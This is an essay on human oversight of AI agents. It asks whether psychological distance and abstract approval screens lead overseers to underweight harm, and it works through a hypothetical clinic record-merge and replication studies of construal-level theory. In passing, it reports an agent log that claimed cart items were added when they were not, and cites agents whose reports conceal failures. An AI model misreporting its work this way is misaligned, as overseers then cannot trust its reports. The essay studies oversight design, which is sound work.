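# Psychological distance and the weighing of harm in human oversight of AI

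## What an overseer sees, and what it means to underweight harm

In human oversight of AI, a person supervises an AI system and can influence what it does or what follows from it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists several kinds of influence: stepping in while the system runs, reversing a faulty decision afterwards, or adjusting the settings to improve later results. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. An overseer is anyone who can approve, stop or correct what an AI system does. That may be a safety officer or an IT administrator, but very often it is the user, who also wants the job done.

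Overseers usually read a line of text about an action. They seldom see the action itself and hardly ever meet the people it affects. Construal-level theory, from social psychology, links this kind of distance to more abstract thinking. If abstract thinking in turn makes harm count for less, overseers will tend to approve actions too readily for the sake of speed. Whether they do is an empirical question that is easy to muddle, because overseers can also make bad approvals for reasons unrelated to distance.

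### What is on the screen

Overseeing older systems was a narrow task. A judge, for example, saw a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending and had to decide how far to trust it. AI agents pursue a goal through many steps, using software tools, and produce far more for an overseer to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what an agent's overseer would have to follow: its written reasoning, the tools it selects and the inputs it gives them, its plans, its exchanges with other components, and the content it produces. This material arrives faster than a person can read it, so interfaces rely on abstracted representations, meaning summaries, labels, scores, icons or totals that stand in for the action and its effects.

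What an overseer sees depends partly on the stage of the work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers who work with software agents set limits beforehand, draft plans with the agent, watch it run and review the result. Six kinds of display cover most of that work.

The smallest is the permission prompt. Claude Code, the programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can stop and ask the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, as *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. These prompts are getting rarer. In August 2026 the company made an automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that manual approval comes back if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

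A plan shows an overseer more, since it sets out the steps an agent intends to take. Claude Code has a plan mode for this, which Anthropic recommends for exploring a codebase before changing it.

Activity summaries cover what the agent has already done. Magentic-UI, an interface for agents that operate a web browser, describes each action in a line of text, folds groups of actions into a short summary, and keeps screenshots alongside. These accounts can be false. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who was using the system to add a pizza, garlic puffs and fries to an online shopping cart. The log listed all three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

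Risk scores compress further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a coloured signal on each approval request: green for an action that is easy to undo, yellow for one that is hard to undo, red for one that is irreversible. A numerical scale appears in Anthropic's own research, where a model graded the harm in past sessions from 0 to 10. A 0 is a reversible change confined to the user's workspace, a 7 is damage like deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. (Anthropic applied this scale after the fact, to compare sessions. It is the nearest current relative of a score on an approval screen.)

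Dashboards show totals rather than individual actions. The administrator overview in Microsoft's Agent 365 service shows the number of agents in the organisation, the number of people who used one in the last 30 days, the hours the agents worked, and the number of agents "at risk", meaning those with severe security problems.

The raw log is at the other extreme. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for long-running agents. Its console tab shows a log of every turn of the agent's work, with counts of the tokens (fragments of text) that the model processed. The interface also has a skimmable feed and a chart of the time spent on each task, for people who would rather not read the log.

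In these examples, the standard fields describe the agent and its work: commands, steps, hours, and whether an action is reversible. The people affected appear only if the agent or a designer has included them. For agents that act in live accounts, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, has the overseer routinely ask which consequence for an affected party has been left out.

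Some condensing of what an overseer sees is unavoidable. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. Checking every reply would use up the time she meant to save, but overall patterns are too coarse to show whether the agent respects her commitments, such as keeping unpublished work confidential.

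### Distance from people, abstraction on the screen

Psychological distance is how far removed something feels from oneself, here and now. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman distinguish four dimensions of it. Something can be remote in time (next year rather than tomorrow) or in space (another continent rather than next door). A person can be socially remote, as strangers and people unlike oneself are. An event can also be hypothetical, meaning that it will probably never happen. Distance is always measured from the self, so the same patient is near to her nurse and far from an engineer who has never visited the clinic.

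Construal level is how abstractly someone thinks about something. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, illustrate it with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the celebration of a couple's love. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. The guest has moved from a high-level construal, which keeps purpose and gist, to a low-level construal, which keeps concrete detail. According to the theory, distance on any of the four dimensions pushes thought towards the high level.

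Oversight can be "remote" because the overseer is distant from the people affected or because the screen shows only abstract information, and either can occur without the other. A receptionist who has known a clinic's patients for twenty years may approve a change to their records after reading only a one-line summary. A contractor on another continent may have every record open, with names, birth dates and prescriptions.

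Construal level differs from both because it is how abstractly the overseer thinks. The receptionist may read her one line and picture a particular man's heart tablets, while the contractor may scroll through full prescriptions and think "data cleaning". Trope and Liberman hold that people think more abstractly about remote things, and that thinking abstractly makes things feel more remote. But a terse screen need not produce abstract thought, as the receptionist example shows, so it may not have the same effect as a distant patient. An experiment on terse screens is therefore not by itself a test of distance.

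### 4,000 clinic records

A hypothetical example can define "underweight" precisely. A group of clinics has an AI agent tidy its patient database. The agent flags 4,000 records as duplicates and proposes to merge them, which would save 60 hours of staff time, worth $3,000. But 0.5% of the merges would combine records of different people, leaving 20 patients with mixed medication lists. In this example, the expected cost is $400 per patient, averaged over many mix-ups that somebody catches at the front desk and a few that cause serious harm. The total expected harm is therefore $8,000. The agent asks the practice manager for approval.

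She approves when the benefit exceeds the harm as she counts it:

benefit > w × p × N × c

N is the number of records (4,000) and c is the cost per error ($400). The error rate p is her estimate, which may differ from the true rate. The harm weight w is the fraction of the expected harm she counts when weighing it against the benefit, so at w = 0.5 a dollar of harm to patients offsets fifty cents of saved staff time.

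Suppose she has the error rate right. She then approves only if 3,000 > w × 8,000, so w must be below 0.375, which means disregarding more than three fifths of the harm. If w is between 0.375 and 1, she underweights the harm but still correctly refuses. At w = 0.6, for example, she counts the harm as $4,800, more than the $3,000 benefit. Distance could therefore lower w without changing this decision, and its effect would show only when benefit and harm are closer in size.

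Now suppose she counts harm in full but believes that the error rate is 0.1%. She expects four bad merges and $1,600 of harm, and she approves. Nothing is wrong with her weighing. She has a number wrong. (With w at 1, the tipping point is an error rate of 0.1875%, or between seven and eight patients.)

The purpose of the formula is to separate beliefs from weights, and the dollar figures are a convenience. Many people would refuse to put medication errors and staff hours on one scale, and a careful manager might want a margin for bad luck, but neither objection affects that purpose.

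### Four routes to one bad approval

A manager who has correct beliefs but gives harm a weight of 0.2 counts $1,600 of harm. The manager who gives harm full weight but believes the error rate is 0.1% counts the same amount, so their approvals look identical.

Two other managers can approve a request without either fault. One reads in the prompt that the agent will merge 4,000 duplicate records and save 60 hours, but not that some of those records belong to different people, so she has no harm to weigh. The other could see the error rate by opening a panel one click away, but doesn't because this is the fortieth request of the day.

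| Why the manager approves | Harm weight (w) | Error rate in her mind | Harm she counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives the harm too little weight | 0.2 | 0.5% | $1,600 |
| She thinks the harm unlikely | 1 | 0.1% | $1,600 |
| The screen omits the harm | 1 | none | $0 |
| She does not look | 1 | none | $0 |

For comparison, a manager who knows the true rate and counts the harm in full arrives at $8,000 and refuses.

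Each route calls for a different repair. A photograph of a patient might conceivably raise a low w, but it wouldn't help a manager who has the wrong error rate. Putting the error rate on the prompt helps if the screen omitted it, but not if the overseer isn't reading. Sensible design can also cause omissions. A database merge with a good backup is easy to undo, so a signal of reversibility would show green, even though nobody can undo a tablet that a patient has already swallowed. The agent itself may also be the source of an omission, and Mitchell and colleagues point to agents whose reports conceal failures.

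These distinctions are not always clear. A manager who cares little about strangers will probably also open fewer panels, so a low weight can be the reason for not looking. Likelihood is harder to separate because it is one of the four dimensions of psychological distance. An improbable harm counts as distant under the theory, but the formula already discounts it, correctly, through p. Underweighting is any discount beyond that. People who take less care over a harm after learning that it is less likely may only be accounting for its lower probability.

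The definition of effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues propose helps to place the routes. On their account an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including the risk and how to avert it.
- Self-control: she can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes being able to keep her attention on the task.
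- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce risk, with suitable regard for the other interests at stake.

Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The manager who thinks errors are rare and the manager whose screen omits them both lack epistemic access. So does the manager who leaves the panel shut, though the cause may be a failure of self-control. Sterz and colleagues illustrate such a failure with a job so dull that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. A low harm weight is harder to classify. It fits best under intentions, but a manager with w at 0.2 may sincerely want her patients to be safe.

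None of the four routes involves the overseer's causal power, because in the example a refusal would have worked. But a refusal doesn't always work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the overseer is receiving a notification. In that case, giving the harm more weight won't help the patients.

The practice manager's intentions may also conflict, because she is responsible for the patients' safety but her own staff get the 60 hours back. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict and give the similar case of a recruiter who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfair selection. A manager under pressure to save hours might approve the merge even if all 20 patients were sitting in her waiting room, so an observer could easily mistake the effect of that pressure for an effect of distance.

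Evidence on distance and oversight therefore has to be sorted by route before it can support or undermine the prediction that distant overseers underweight harm. In the cleanest test of w, researchers tell people what the harm is and how likely it is, check that they have understood, and then vary only how far away the victims are. If a study instead adds detail to the screen and people refuse more often, they may be weighing harm more heavily, or they may have learned something new. Field data are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is consistent with all four routes and also with most of the commands having been harmless.

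## What construal-level theory predicts for an overseer

The argument that remote overseers will underweight harm assumes that psychological distance makes people think more abstractly, and that thinking abstractly makes them give less weight to harm. The first claim is an explicit part of construal-level theory (CLT). The second is an inference from the theory, and whether it holds depends largely on what the overseer thinks the purpose of her task is.

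On the direct-link account, distance from a victim makes it easier to harm or neglect them, regardless of how abstractly one thinks about them. A manager could picture every tablet a distant patient takes and still care less about him than about a patient she knows.

### Where the abstraction comes from

Trope and Liberman, in *Temporal Construal* (2003), attribute the link between distance and abstract thinking to habit. People usually know few details about far-off events and can often put off thinking about them. They learn to think about such events in general terms, and continue to do so even when they know as much about a distant event as a near one. Adding details about a distant harm to an overseer's screen therefore might not be enough to remove the effect of distance.

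A high-level construal of an action keeps the goal and drops the means. In a 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked people to imagine doing activities such as reading a science fiction book, either tomorrow or next year, and to describe them. People gave descriptions like "broadening my horizons" more often for next year and ones like "flipping pages" more often for tomorrow.

An AI overseer might think abstractly even about people nearby. A prompt that reads "merge 4,000 duplicate records" is equally abstract whether the patients live next door or overseas. If reading it makes the practice manager think abstractly, the second link applies to her even if the first, from distance to abstraction, does not hold. Failed replications of distance effects would then not remove the worry.

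But this version has to assume that terse text produces abstract thought, and the receptionist is a counterexample. Experimenters who manipulate construal level directly often give people an unrelated warm-up task, such as explaining why, rather than how, they stay healthy, and then ask everyone to judge the same description. These experiments provide evidence about people who are thinking abstractly, but only indirect evidence about people who read abstract descriptions on a screen.

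Abstraction may also create a feeling of distance. *The effect of level of construal on the temporal distance of activity* (Liberman, Trope and colleagues, 2007) reports four studies in which people who thought about why someone does an activity, rather than how, judged a more distant time suitable for it. By extension, a summary that states only an agent's purpose might make nearby patients feel remote, in which case the direct link would apply. But the studies concerned when to act, not how close anyone felt to the people affected.

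### Findings that suggest less caution

The best-known prediction of CLT is that distance should make people care more about an action's desirability (the value of its end) and less about its feasibility (how easy the end is to reach), because the end is the high-level feature.

Liberman and Trope tested this in 1998 with students at Tel Aviv University, who chose one course assignment to start immediately and another to start nine weeks later. They would have a week for each. The easy assignments had readings in Hebrew and the hard ones had readings in English. Some topics were interesting, like romantic love, and others were dull, like the history of social psychology. For the immediate assignment, students gave up interest for ease. For the later one, they gave up ease for interest. (Calderon and colleagues retested the 1998 paper's first study, on how people describe activities, but not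 this one.)

Efficiency is a matter of feasibility, so a remote manager who focuses on having a tidy database will not necessarily ignore the 0.5% of the agent's merges that go wrong. Suppose her staff could compare the flagged records by hand, which would take 60 hours and avoid the bad merges. That option resembles the hard assignment on the interesting topic, so distance should make it more attractive. The desirability findings predict a preference for efficiency only if the manager treats the saved hours as the end and the errors as a practical problem.

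Overseers also choose for other people, whom CLT treats as socially distant. *The impact of desirability and feasibility considerations for self and others* reports four studies of this. As the theory predicts, people gave desirability more weight when predicting what others would prefer or when choosing for them. The same ambiguity applies here, since a correct medication list is highly desirable to a patient.

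Distance in time matters most for rules that overseers set in advance. In another of the 1998 studies, people planned how many hours they would spend on activities such as studying, paid work and watching television. They planned 81.5 hours for a week a year away and 67.5 for the coming week. People who planned more academic hours for the coming week planned fewer hours for everything else, but this trade-off disappeared when they planned the distant week. A manager who writes next year's oversight policy might likewise promise more checking than her staff have time for.

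Trope and Liberman suggest that people who overcommit may be underweighting the difficulty rather than misjudging it. This would explain why repeated overruns don't seem to stop them from overcommitting. The practice manager's equivalent error would be giving the harm too little weight (a low w) rather than misjudging its probability (a wrong p).

The clearest support for the second link comes from *The Pros and Cons of Temporally Near and Distant Action* (Eyal et al., 2004), which found that people consider the cons of an action only if the pros are good enough, but consider the pros regardless of the cons. Eyal and colleagues concluded that pros belong to a higher construal level. Pros should therefore gain influence with distance. In an approval request, the 60 saved hours are a reason to merge and the 20 endangered patients are a reason not to, so the theory predicts that a remote manager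 will lean towards approval.

Even this prediction depends on which action she is considering. If the agent will proceed unless somebody stops it, the manager may be deciding whether to intervene. Patient safety is then a reason to intervene, and lost staff time is a reason not to. By the same logic, distance should make her more likely to stop the merge.

An older account also predicts less caution with distance, but does not rely on abstraction. In conflict theories of motivation, attraction to a good outcome and aversion to a bad one both weaken with distance, but aversion weakens faster. Having houseguests looks better months ahead because the inconvenience has faded more than the pleasure. If harms always faded faster than benefits, w would fall with distance almost by definition. But Trope and Liberman report that research on money has found little support for this, and that people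 discount delayed losses less steeply than delayed gains.

Gambling experiments are a third source of the prediction. In CLT, a bet's payoff is high-level and its odds are low-level, because people care about the odds only if the prize is worth having. Sagristano, Trope and Liberman (2002), as described in *Temporal Construal*, asked people how much they would bid to play each of 20 bets. The chance of winning ranged from 10% to 90%, and the prizes varied so that likely and unlikely wins had the same average value. People bid most for likely small wins when they would play that day, but most for unlikely large wins when they would play two months later. *Temporal Distance Reduces the Attractiveness of P-bets Compared to $-bets* extends the effect to real choices with substantial money at stake.

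The bets in Sagristano's experiment offered only prizes, while the clinic merge combines a nearly certain benefit with an unlikely and possibly serious harm. If distance makes people attend to the size of an outcome and neglect its odds, a rare medication disaster should weigh more heavily on the manager's decision as distance grows, and she should become more careful. To predict from these results that she would gamble on a remote outcome, we have to assume that she regards the saved hours as the prize and the bad merges as a small chance of winning less than all of it.

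The fourth finding, on estimates of risk, comes from *Thinking Concretely Increases the Perceived Likelihood of Risks* (Lermer, Streicher and colleagues, 2016). Its first study had 93 participants, all students or alumni of a Bavarian university. One group named a broader category for each of 30 things, such as "plant" for "flower". Another named a narrower one, such as "rose", and a control group skipped the task. Everyone then estimated the chance that a person in Germany would die from each of 12 causes within a year. The abstract group gave lower estimates than the concrete group for all 12, although only half of the differences were statistically significant. The concrete group also gave higher estimates than the control group for all but the rarest causes, so at least part of the gap arose because concrete thinking raised the estimates.

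In the formula, this changes p, not w. The change can make estimates more accurate. Everyone overestimated the rarest causes of death, and the abstract group came closer to the official statistics. But people tend to underestimate common risks, and the clinic's error rate of 1 in 200 would count as common in the study's grouping. A manager thinking abstractly might therefore underestimate it further and approve for that reason.

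### Findings that point towards caution

Construal-level theory (CLT) can also predict that an act seems worse from a distance, because principles are abstract and people think about distant acts more abstractly. Trope and Liberman use the example of a student who copies from a neighbour's exam. From a distance, people should think of this as "cheating", which sounds worse than "peeking at my neighbor's exam to compare answers".

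In *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008) tested this idea in four studies. In the first, people interpreted more distant offences in terms of moral principles rather than circumstances. According to *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences*, for example, they saw cleaning the house with an old flag as "desecrating a national symbol" rather than "cutting a flag into rags". In the next two studies, people judged offensive acts more severely when they imagined them further away in time or from a more distant social perspective. In the last, people judged good deeds, such as adopting a disabled child, more favourably when they imagined them further away in time.

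If this carries over to oversight, a remote manager should be stricter than one who knows the patients. But the details in these stories tend to excuse the act. In one, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it, so nobody has harmed the animal for food. Someone who overlooks that detail will condemn the family more. In the clinic, the details count against the merge, because two patients have similar names and one of them takes a blood thinner. A manager who overlooks those details has less reason to object. Overlooking the circumstances can therefore make people judge the acts in the stories more harshly and the merge more leniently.

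The direction of the effect is also disputed. In *Construal levels and moral judgment*, Gong and Medin (2012) changed how abstractly students were thinking rather than how distant the offence was, and those thinking more abstractly judged the offence more mildly. Gong and Medin raise the possibility that distance and construal level affect judgment separately. If so, a study that varies distance can't establish the second link.

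Distance may change what people base their judgments on without making them harsher or milder overall. In *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions* (2015), people judged how responsible a man called Alex was for what he did. Those far from Alex were no harsher on average than those near him. But distal intent, roughly an aim directed at the eventual outcome, raised their ratings of his responsibility by 1.83 points, compared with 0.83 points among those near him. A distant overseer who judged an AI agent the same way would give a lot of weight to its stated aim of tidying the records, and less to what it might do along the way.

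Zang, Zheng and Luo (2022), in *Risk sensitivity mediates the relationship between construal level and ethical decision making*, connect abstract thinking with both ethics and caution. In their first study, 67 Chinese students rated how acceptable it was for someone to cut up a national flag for floor cloths, or to eat strong-smelling tofu in a library. The students were less accepting when the person was a stranger than when the person was a good friend. Zang and colleagues treat the stranger as the high-level construal condition, but people may simply forgive their friends. The students also did not say what they themselves would do.

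In the second study, which is closer to a workplace, 87 employees who were also studying for a business degree imagined that a helpful colleague was running a side business on company time, and that the boss had asked whether anyone was doing this. Participants in the high-level condition made choices that Zang and colleagues class as more ethical, were less willing to take risks, and responded more to changes in the level of risk. This seems to conflict with the finding by Lermer and colleagues that abstract thinkers consider bad events less likely. Both could be true if abstract thinkers expect fewer bad outcomes but tolerate less risk. The two effects would then work in opposite directions for the practice manager, and CLT doesn't indicate which is larger.

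Sacrificial dilemmas resemble an approval more closely, because they set a harm against a benefit. In *Up Close & Personal*, Brustman and Horton (2022) gave 311 Americans four such dilemmas in one of three versions. In one dilemma, the passengers of an overloaded lifeboat will drown unless someone throws an injured person overboard. The distal version is set ten years ahead in distant waters, refers to "someone", and gives few details. The proximal version is set a couple of days ahead, uses "I", and describes a smoky fire and a bleeding passenger. The third version was the original text from earlier research.

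On a scale from 0 (completely inappropriate) to 6 (completely appropriate), the sacrifice averaged 3.12 in the distal version and 2.59 in the proximal one. The original averaged 3.23, which was not significantly different from the distal version. Adding distance to the already sparse original made no measurable difference, but the close, vivid version made people less willing to sacrifice someone. Since the proximal text changed the narrator, the timing, the certainty and the amount of detail together, the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

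Greater willingness to sacrifice does not show that people are underweighting harm, either. Throwing one person overboard saves everyone else in the boat, so someone who counts each life in full could endorse it. Readers of the vivid version may have given the victim extra weight or refused to trade lives at all. In the clinic case, by contrast, someone who counts all harm in full would refuse the merge.

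The dilemmas also reveal a gap in the claim that abstraction favours moral principles. "Do not kill" and "save as many people as you can" are both principles. Brustman and Horton interpret the lower ratings for proximal dilemmas as greater reliance on the rule against harm. If abstraction strengthens principles in general, it isn't obvious why that rule should be stronger in proximal dilemmas. CLT needs a separate account of which principle a person will regard as central.

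### What the manager thinks the merge is for

The predictions conflict because construal-level theory assigns whatever serves the main goal to the high level, and that goal can change. It has no rule that places benefits at the high level and harms at the low level.

In one of Trope and Liberman's earlier experiments, people compared a radio that had good sound and a poor clock with one that had poor sound and a good clock. For someone who wants to listen to music, the clock is incidental. People preferred good sound more strongly when the choice concerned the more distant future.

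A second experiment varied the goal while people chose from the same set of short student films, some informative but not funny and others funny but uninformative. When the goal was to learn about a topic, distance strengthened the preference for the informative film. When the goal was to get into a good mood, distance strengthened the preference for the funny one.

For the practice manager, patient safety can play the part of either the sound or the clock. Suppose that she gives harm a weight of 0.4 when she thinks concretely. She counts the expected $8,000 of harm as $3,200, which is just more than the $3,000 benefit, and refuses. If she regards the merge as a way to save staff time, the bad merges are a side effect, and abstract thinking should lower their weight. At 0.3 she counts $2,400 of harm and approves. If she regards it as a way to give every patient one accurate record, a bad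 merge defeats the purpose, and abstract thinking should raise the weight. At 0.6 she counts $4,800 and refuses more firmly. (The weights are invented. The experiments support a direction of change for each goal, not an amount.)

Other ways of seeing the task are possible too:

| What she thinks the merge is for | What a bad merge is to her | Expected effect of abstract thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Saving staff time | A side effect | Harm counts for less |
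| One accurate record per patient | A failure of the task | Harm counts for more |
| A test of her duty not to endanger patients | A breach of principle | Harm counts for more, or she refuses to trade it off |
| Freeing staff to care for more patients | A price for a good end | Harm may count for less |

An overseer's role probably influences which of these she adopts. A safety officer's job is to prevent harm, whereas a user who delegates a task mainly wants it done. If CLT is right, the same terse summary should make the safety officer more cautious and the user less so. An experiment that averaged the two groups together could find no effect of abstraction even if abstraction had affected everyone.

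Many overseers may also regard harm as incidental because approval screens usually describe the agent's work rather than the people affected. This is a claim about how interfaces present work, and it doesn't follow from construal-level theory alone.

Construal-level theory needs added assumptions to predict that an overseer will underweight harm. These are that distance or the display makes her think more abstractly, that she sees the benefit as the point of the action and the harm as a side effect, and that she is not focused mainly on a principle against endangering people.

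### Why distance might matter without abstraction

The direct link requires fewer assumptions about the overseer's goal, and it has support from outside CLT. The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement describes how people with ordinary moral standards stop applying them to a particular act. They may appeal to a worthy cause, describe the act in sanitised language, shift responsibility to an authority or spread it across a group, or ignore or play down the consequences. They may also blame the victims or think of them as less than human.

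Several of these moves are easy for someone who approves an AI agent's work. The manager can call the action "deduplication", tell herself that the agent recommended it, and never learn which 20 patients ended up with the wrong medication lists. She can do this while thinking concretely about rows and fields. Distance contributes mainly by making the consequences easier to ignore. If this is the problem, making her personally answerable for the merge might help more than giving her more detail about it.

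Distance can tilt the manager's decision toward approval only if the victims are further from her than the people who benefit. Her own staff get the 60 hours back, and the patients may be strangers, so distance could lead her to give harm to the patients less weight relative to the benefit. A contractor overseas is equally remote from the staff and the patients. He may care little about either, which would make him careless but not necessarily more inclined to approve.

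Writers on war have long made a more visceral version of this argument. In *Drones, information technology, and distance*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2013) draws on *On Killing*, in which Dave Grossman argues that people find it harder to kill the closer they are to the victim, and hardest when they can see his face. Coeckelbergh adds that, on an account of responsibility going back to Aristotle, people are fully responsible only if they know what they are doing. Someone who kills from far away may not know this in the relevant sense, because he doesn't perceive what he does to another person. A screen can make this worse by presenting a human being as a dot or a piece of data. The operator then sees a target from the start, so he doesn't have to suppress sympathy for a person.

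Coeckelbergh argues that screens can also reduce moral distance. Drone cameras can show individual faces, and crews may watch the same people for days or months. The crews see parents with children, construct stories about those people's lives, and recognise people like themselves. He calls this "empathic bridging". A pilot in an aircraft above the target may see only smoke, while an operator thousands of miles away sees the bodies and the mourners. Physical and moral distance can therefore differ, depending on what the technology lets the operator see and for how long.

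Coeckelbergh relies on philosophical argument and press interviews with military personnel, and he says the subject needs more empirical work. He also concedes that empathic bridging doesn't seem to stop operators from killing. Some reported distress after carrying out the strikes. A practice manager who saw photographs of all 20 patients might likewise feel for them and still approve the merge.

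## Whether the theory's effects replicate

Construal-level theory is relevant to remote oversight only if distance makes people think more abstractly. Most of the early evidence came from small experiments, half of which had 70 participants or fewer. In 2026, Calderon and colleagues published a test with 11,775 participants, in which distance had almost no effect of the kind the theory predicts.

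### Four kinds of distance in 78 labs

The study was a registered report, meaning the journal's reviewers examined the plan before anyone collected data. Seventy-eight labs in 27 countries and regions took part. Each participant did one of four experiments, on distance in time, space, social closeness or likelihood, and received a near or far version at random.

All four experiments measured abstraction with the Behavior Identification Form, which lists everyday actions and asks people to choose between a description of how each is done and a description of why. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". A person's score is the number of "why" descriptions they choose. Calderon and colleagues had first tested five measures of abstraction, and the form was the only one that worked as intended when they told people to imagine events more abstractly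 or more concretely.

In the time experiment, people imagined doing the actions tomorrow or next year. In the space experiment, they imagined having moved to a new home. For participants in Gothenburg, the home was either just outside that city or just outside Kiruna, over 1,200 km away. In the social experiment, they imagined someone else doing the actions. For a 24-year-old British woman, that person might be Hannah, who is 26 and shares several of her interests, or Paul, who is 44 and shares none. In the likelihood experiment, they imagined helping a friend move house if he got a new job, which he had either a 95% or a 5% chance of getting.

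The time and space experiments followed published studies as closely as possible. Calderon and colleagues found no suitable studies to replicate for the other two experiments, so they adapted those designs. The table gives each effect as d, the difference between the far and near groups' average scores in standard deviations. A positive d means distance made people think more abstractly.

| Kind of distance | Original d | d in the 2026 study (95% interval) | Extra "why" answers in the far group |
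|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.32 out of 19 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.11 out of 13 |
| Social closeness | none | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | −1.39 out of 25 |
| Likelihood | none | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 0.06 out of 9 |

If we picked one person at random from each group in the time experiment, a d of 0.92 would mean that the person thinking about next year had the more abstract score about 74% of the time. With a d of 0.08, it would be about 52%, barely better than chance. A researcher would need 4,927 participants to have an 80% probability of detecting an effect that small, and the original study had 32.

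Even the small effect of time was inconsistent. It appeared clearly on five of the 19 actions, but on five others distance made people significantly more concrete.

Distance hardly affected abstraction in these results, and a failure to create distance or to measure abstraction is unlikely to explain why. People rated the far versions as much more distant than the near ones, with differences between 0.98 and 1.98 standard deviations. In the earlier tests, telling people directly to think abstractly had moved scores on the form by 1.42 standard deviations, so the form could detect abstraction.

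The social result needs a separate explanation because it was the opposite of what the theory predicts. People described Hannah's actions more abstractly than Paul's, although Hannah was the one who resembled them. A reviewer had warned that the abstract descriptions on the form also tend to be nicer ("showing friendliness" is a kinder account of greeting someone than "saying hello"), and separate groups of raters confirmed this. Participants apparently gave Hannah the more flattering descriptions, since the gap between her and Paul was widest for actions whose abstract description was much nicer. When Calderon and colleagues estimated the effect for actions whose two descriptions were equally pleasant, it was 0.006.

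This correction removes an embarrassing result for CLT but doesn't support the theory, because CLT predicts a positive effect and the corrected effect is zero. The same correction helped the theory slightly on temporal distance, raising the effect from 0.08 to 0.12.

### Objections to the study

The journal also published two commentaries. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* defends the theory and argues that the replication did not meet normal research standards. It objects that many participants were inattentive, that some were not native speakers of the language they answered in, and that some translations lost the original meaning. It also calls the manipulations of distance confusing, weak or confounded with pleasantness.

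Inattention was common, with about 17% of participants unable to recall correctly what they had been asked to imagine, such as when the actions would take place. When Calderon and colleagues excluded them, the effect of time was still 0.08, although the interval around it now just included zero.

However, someone can pass a memory question by remembering the words "next year" without having thought about next year while choosing between two descriptions of brushing teeth. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood (2021), in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, did more to address this. They had students at the University of California, Davis select the date one day or one year ahead and then spend a full minute imagining their lives at that point. They excluded anyone who got the date wrong. The 485 remaining students chose an average of 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25 for next year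 and 12.60 for tomorrow (d = 0.28).

This is the best evidence here that distance in time has some effect. The two studies' results are also closer than they look, because the 95% interval in the Davis study runs from 0.10 to 0.46, and a true effect a little above 0.1 would fit both. Even the Davis estimate of 0.28 is less than a third of the original effect.

The complaint about translations is less convincing. Bad translations should weaken the effect in only some languages, but Calderon and colleagues found no evidence that any of the four effects varied across the 15 languages or between countries. That doesn't fully answer the point about non-native speakers, who could have taken part at any lab.

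The commentary's argument that the manipulations were weak is stronger than the large distance ratings suggest. Each participant rated a distance from an experiment they had not taken part in. The ratings therefore show that next year seems far away when people are asked about it, but it may not seem as far away while they are filling in the form. However, the labs whose participants perceived the largest differences in distance did not find larger effects on abstraction.

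The commentary also reports a reanalysis of some of the data and a new replication, both of which show an effect of time. Calderon and colleagues found a small effect of time in the multi-lab study too, so the disagreement about time is mostly over the size of the effect. The commentary's new results provide no support for effects of space, social closeness or likelihood.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, the other commentary, also discusses the study's design and measurement, but does not conclude that the theory has succeeded or failed. Measurement is a limitation because CLT describes abstraction in several ways, including the use of broad categories, and the form covers only the contrast between why and how. A practice manager who thinks of 20 patients as "records" is using a broad category, and the form might not detect it. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this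 gap. They do not appear to have replied to either commentary as of early December 2026.

### How the older evidence came to look so strong

Before the multi-lab study, the literature seemed to favour CLT heavily. In 2015, Soderberg and colleagues combined 310 estimates, from 125 studies, of how distance affects abstraction. They found a medium-sized effect, which was about 0.50 for distance in time. They also found a medium-sized effect across 426 estimates of later effects, such as those on evaluations and behaviour.

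If researchers publish studies that find an effect and shelve those that don't, the average in a meta-analysis like this one will be too high. Sánchez and colleagues' list of earlier studies using the Behavior Identification Form suggests this may have happened. Four published studies with 26 to 68 participants found effects from 0.54 to 0.88. The largest study on the list, with 897 participants, found a small effect in the opposite direction and was never published. Sánchez and colleagues, who include Soderberg's co-author Ledgerwood, conclude in their 2021 paper that the 2015 analysis probably overestimated the effect.

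In a 2024 preprint, Maier and colleagues reanalysed Soderberg's data with a method that averages over different assumptions about publication bias. According to Calderon and colleagues, the corrected effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results than studies of that size should have produced, even if the effects were real.

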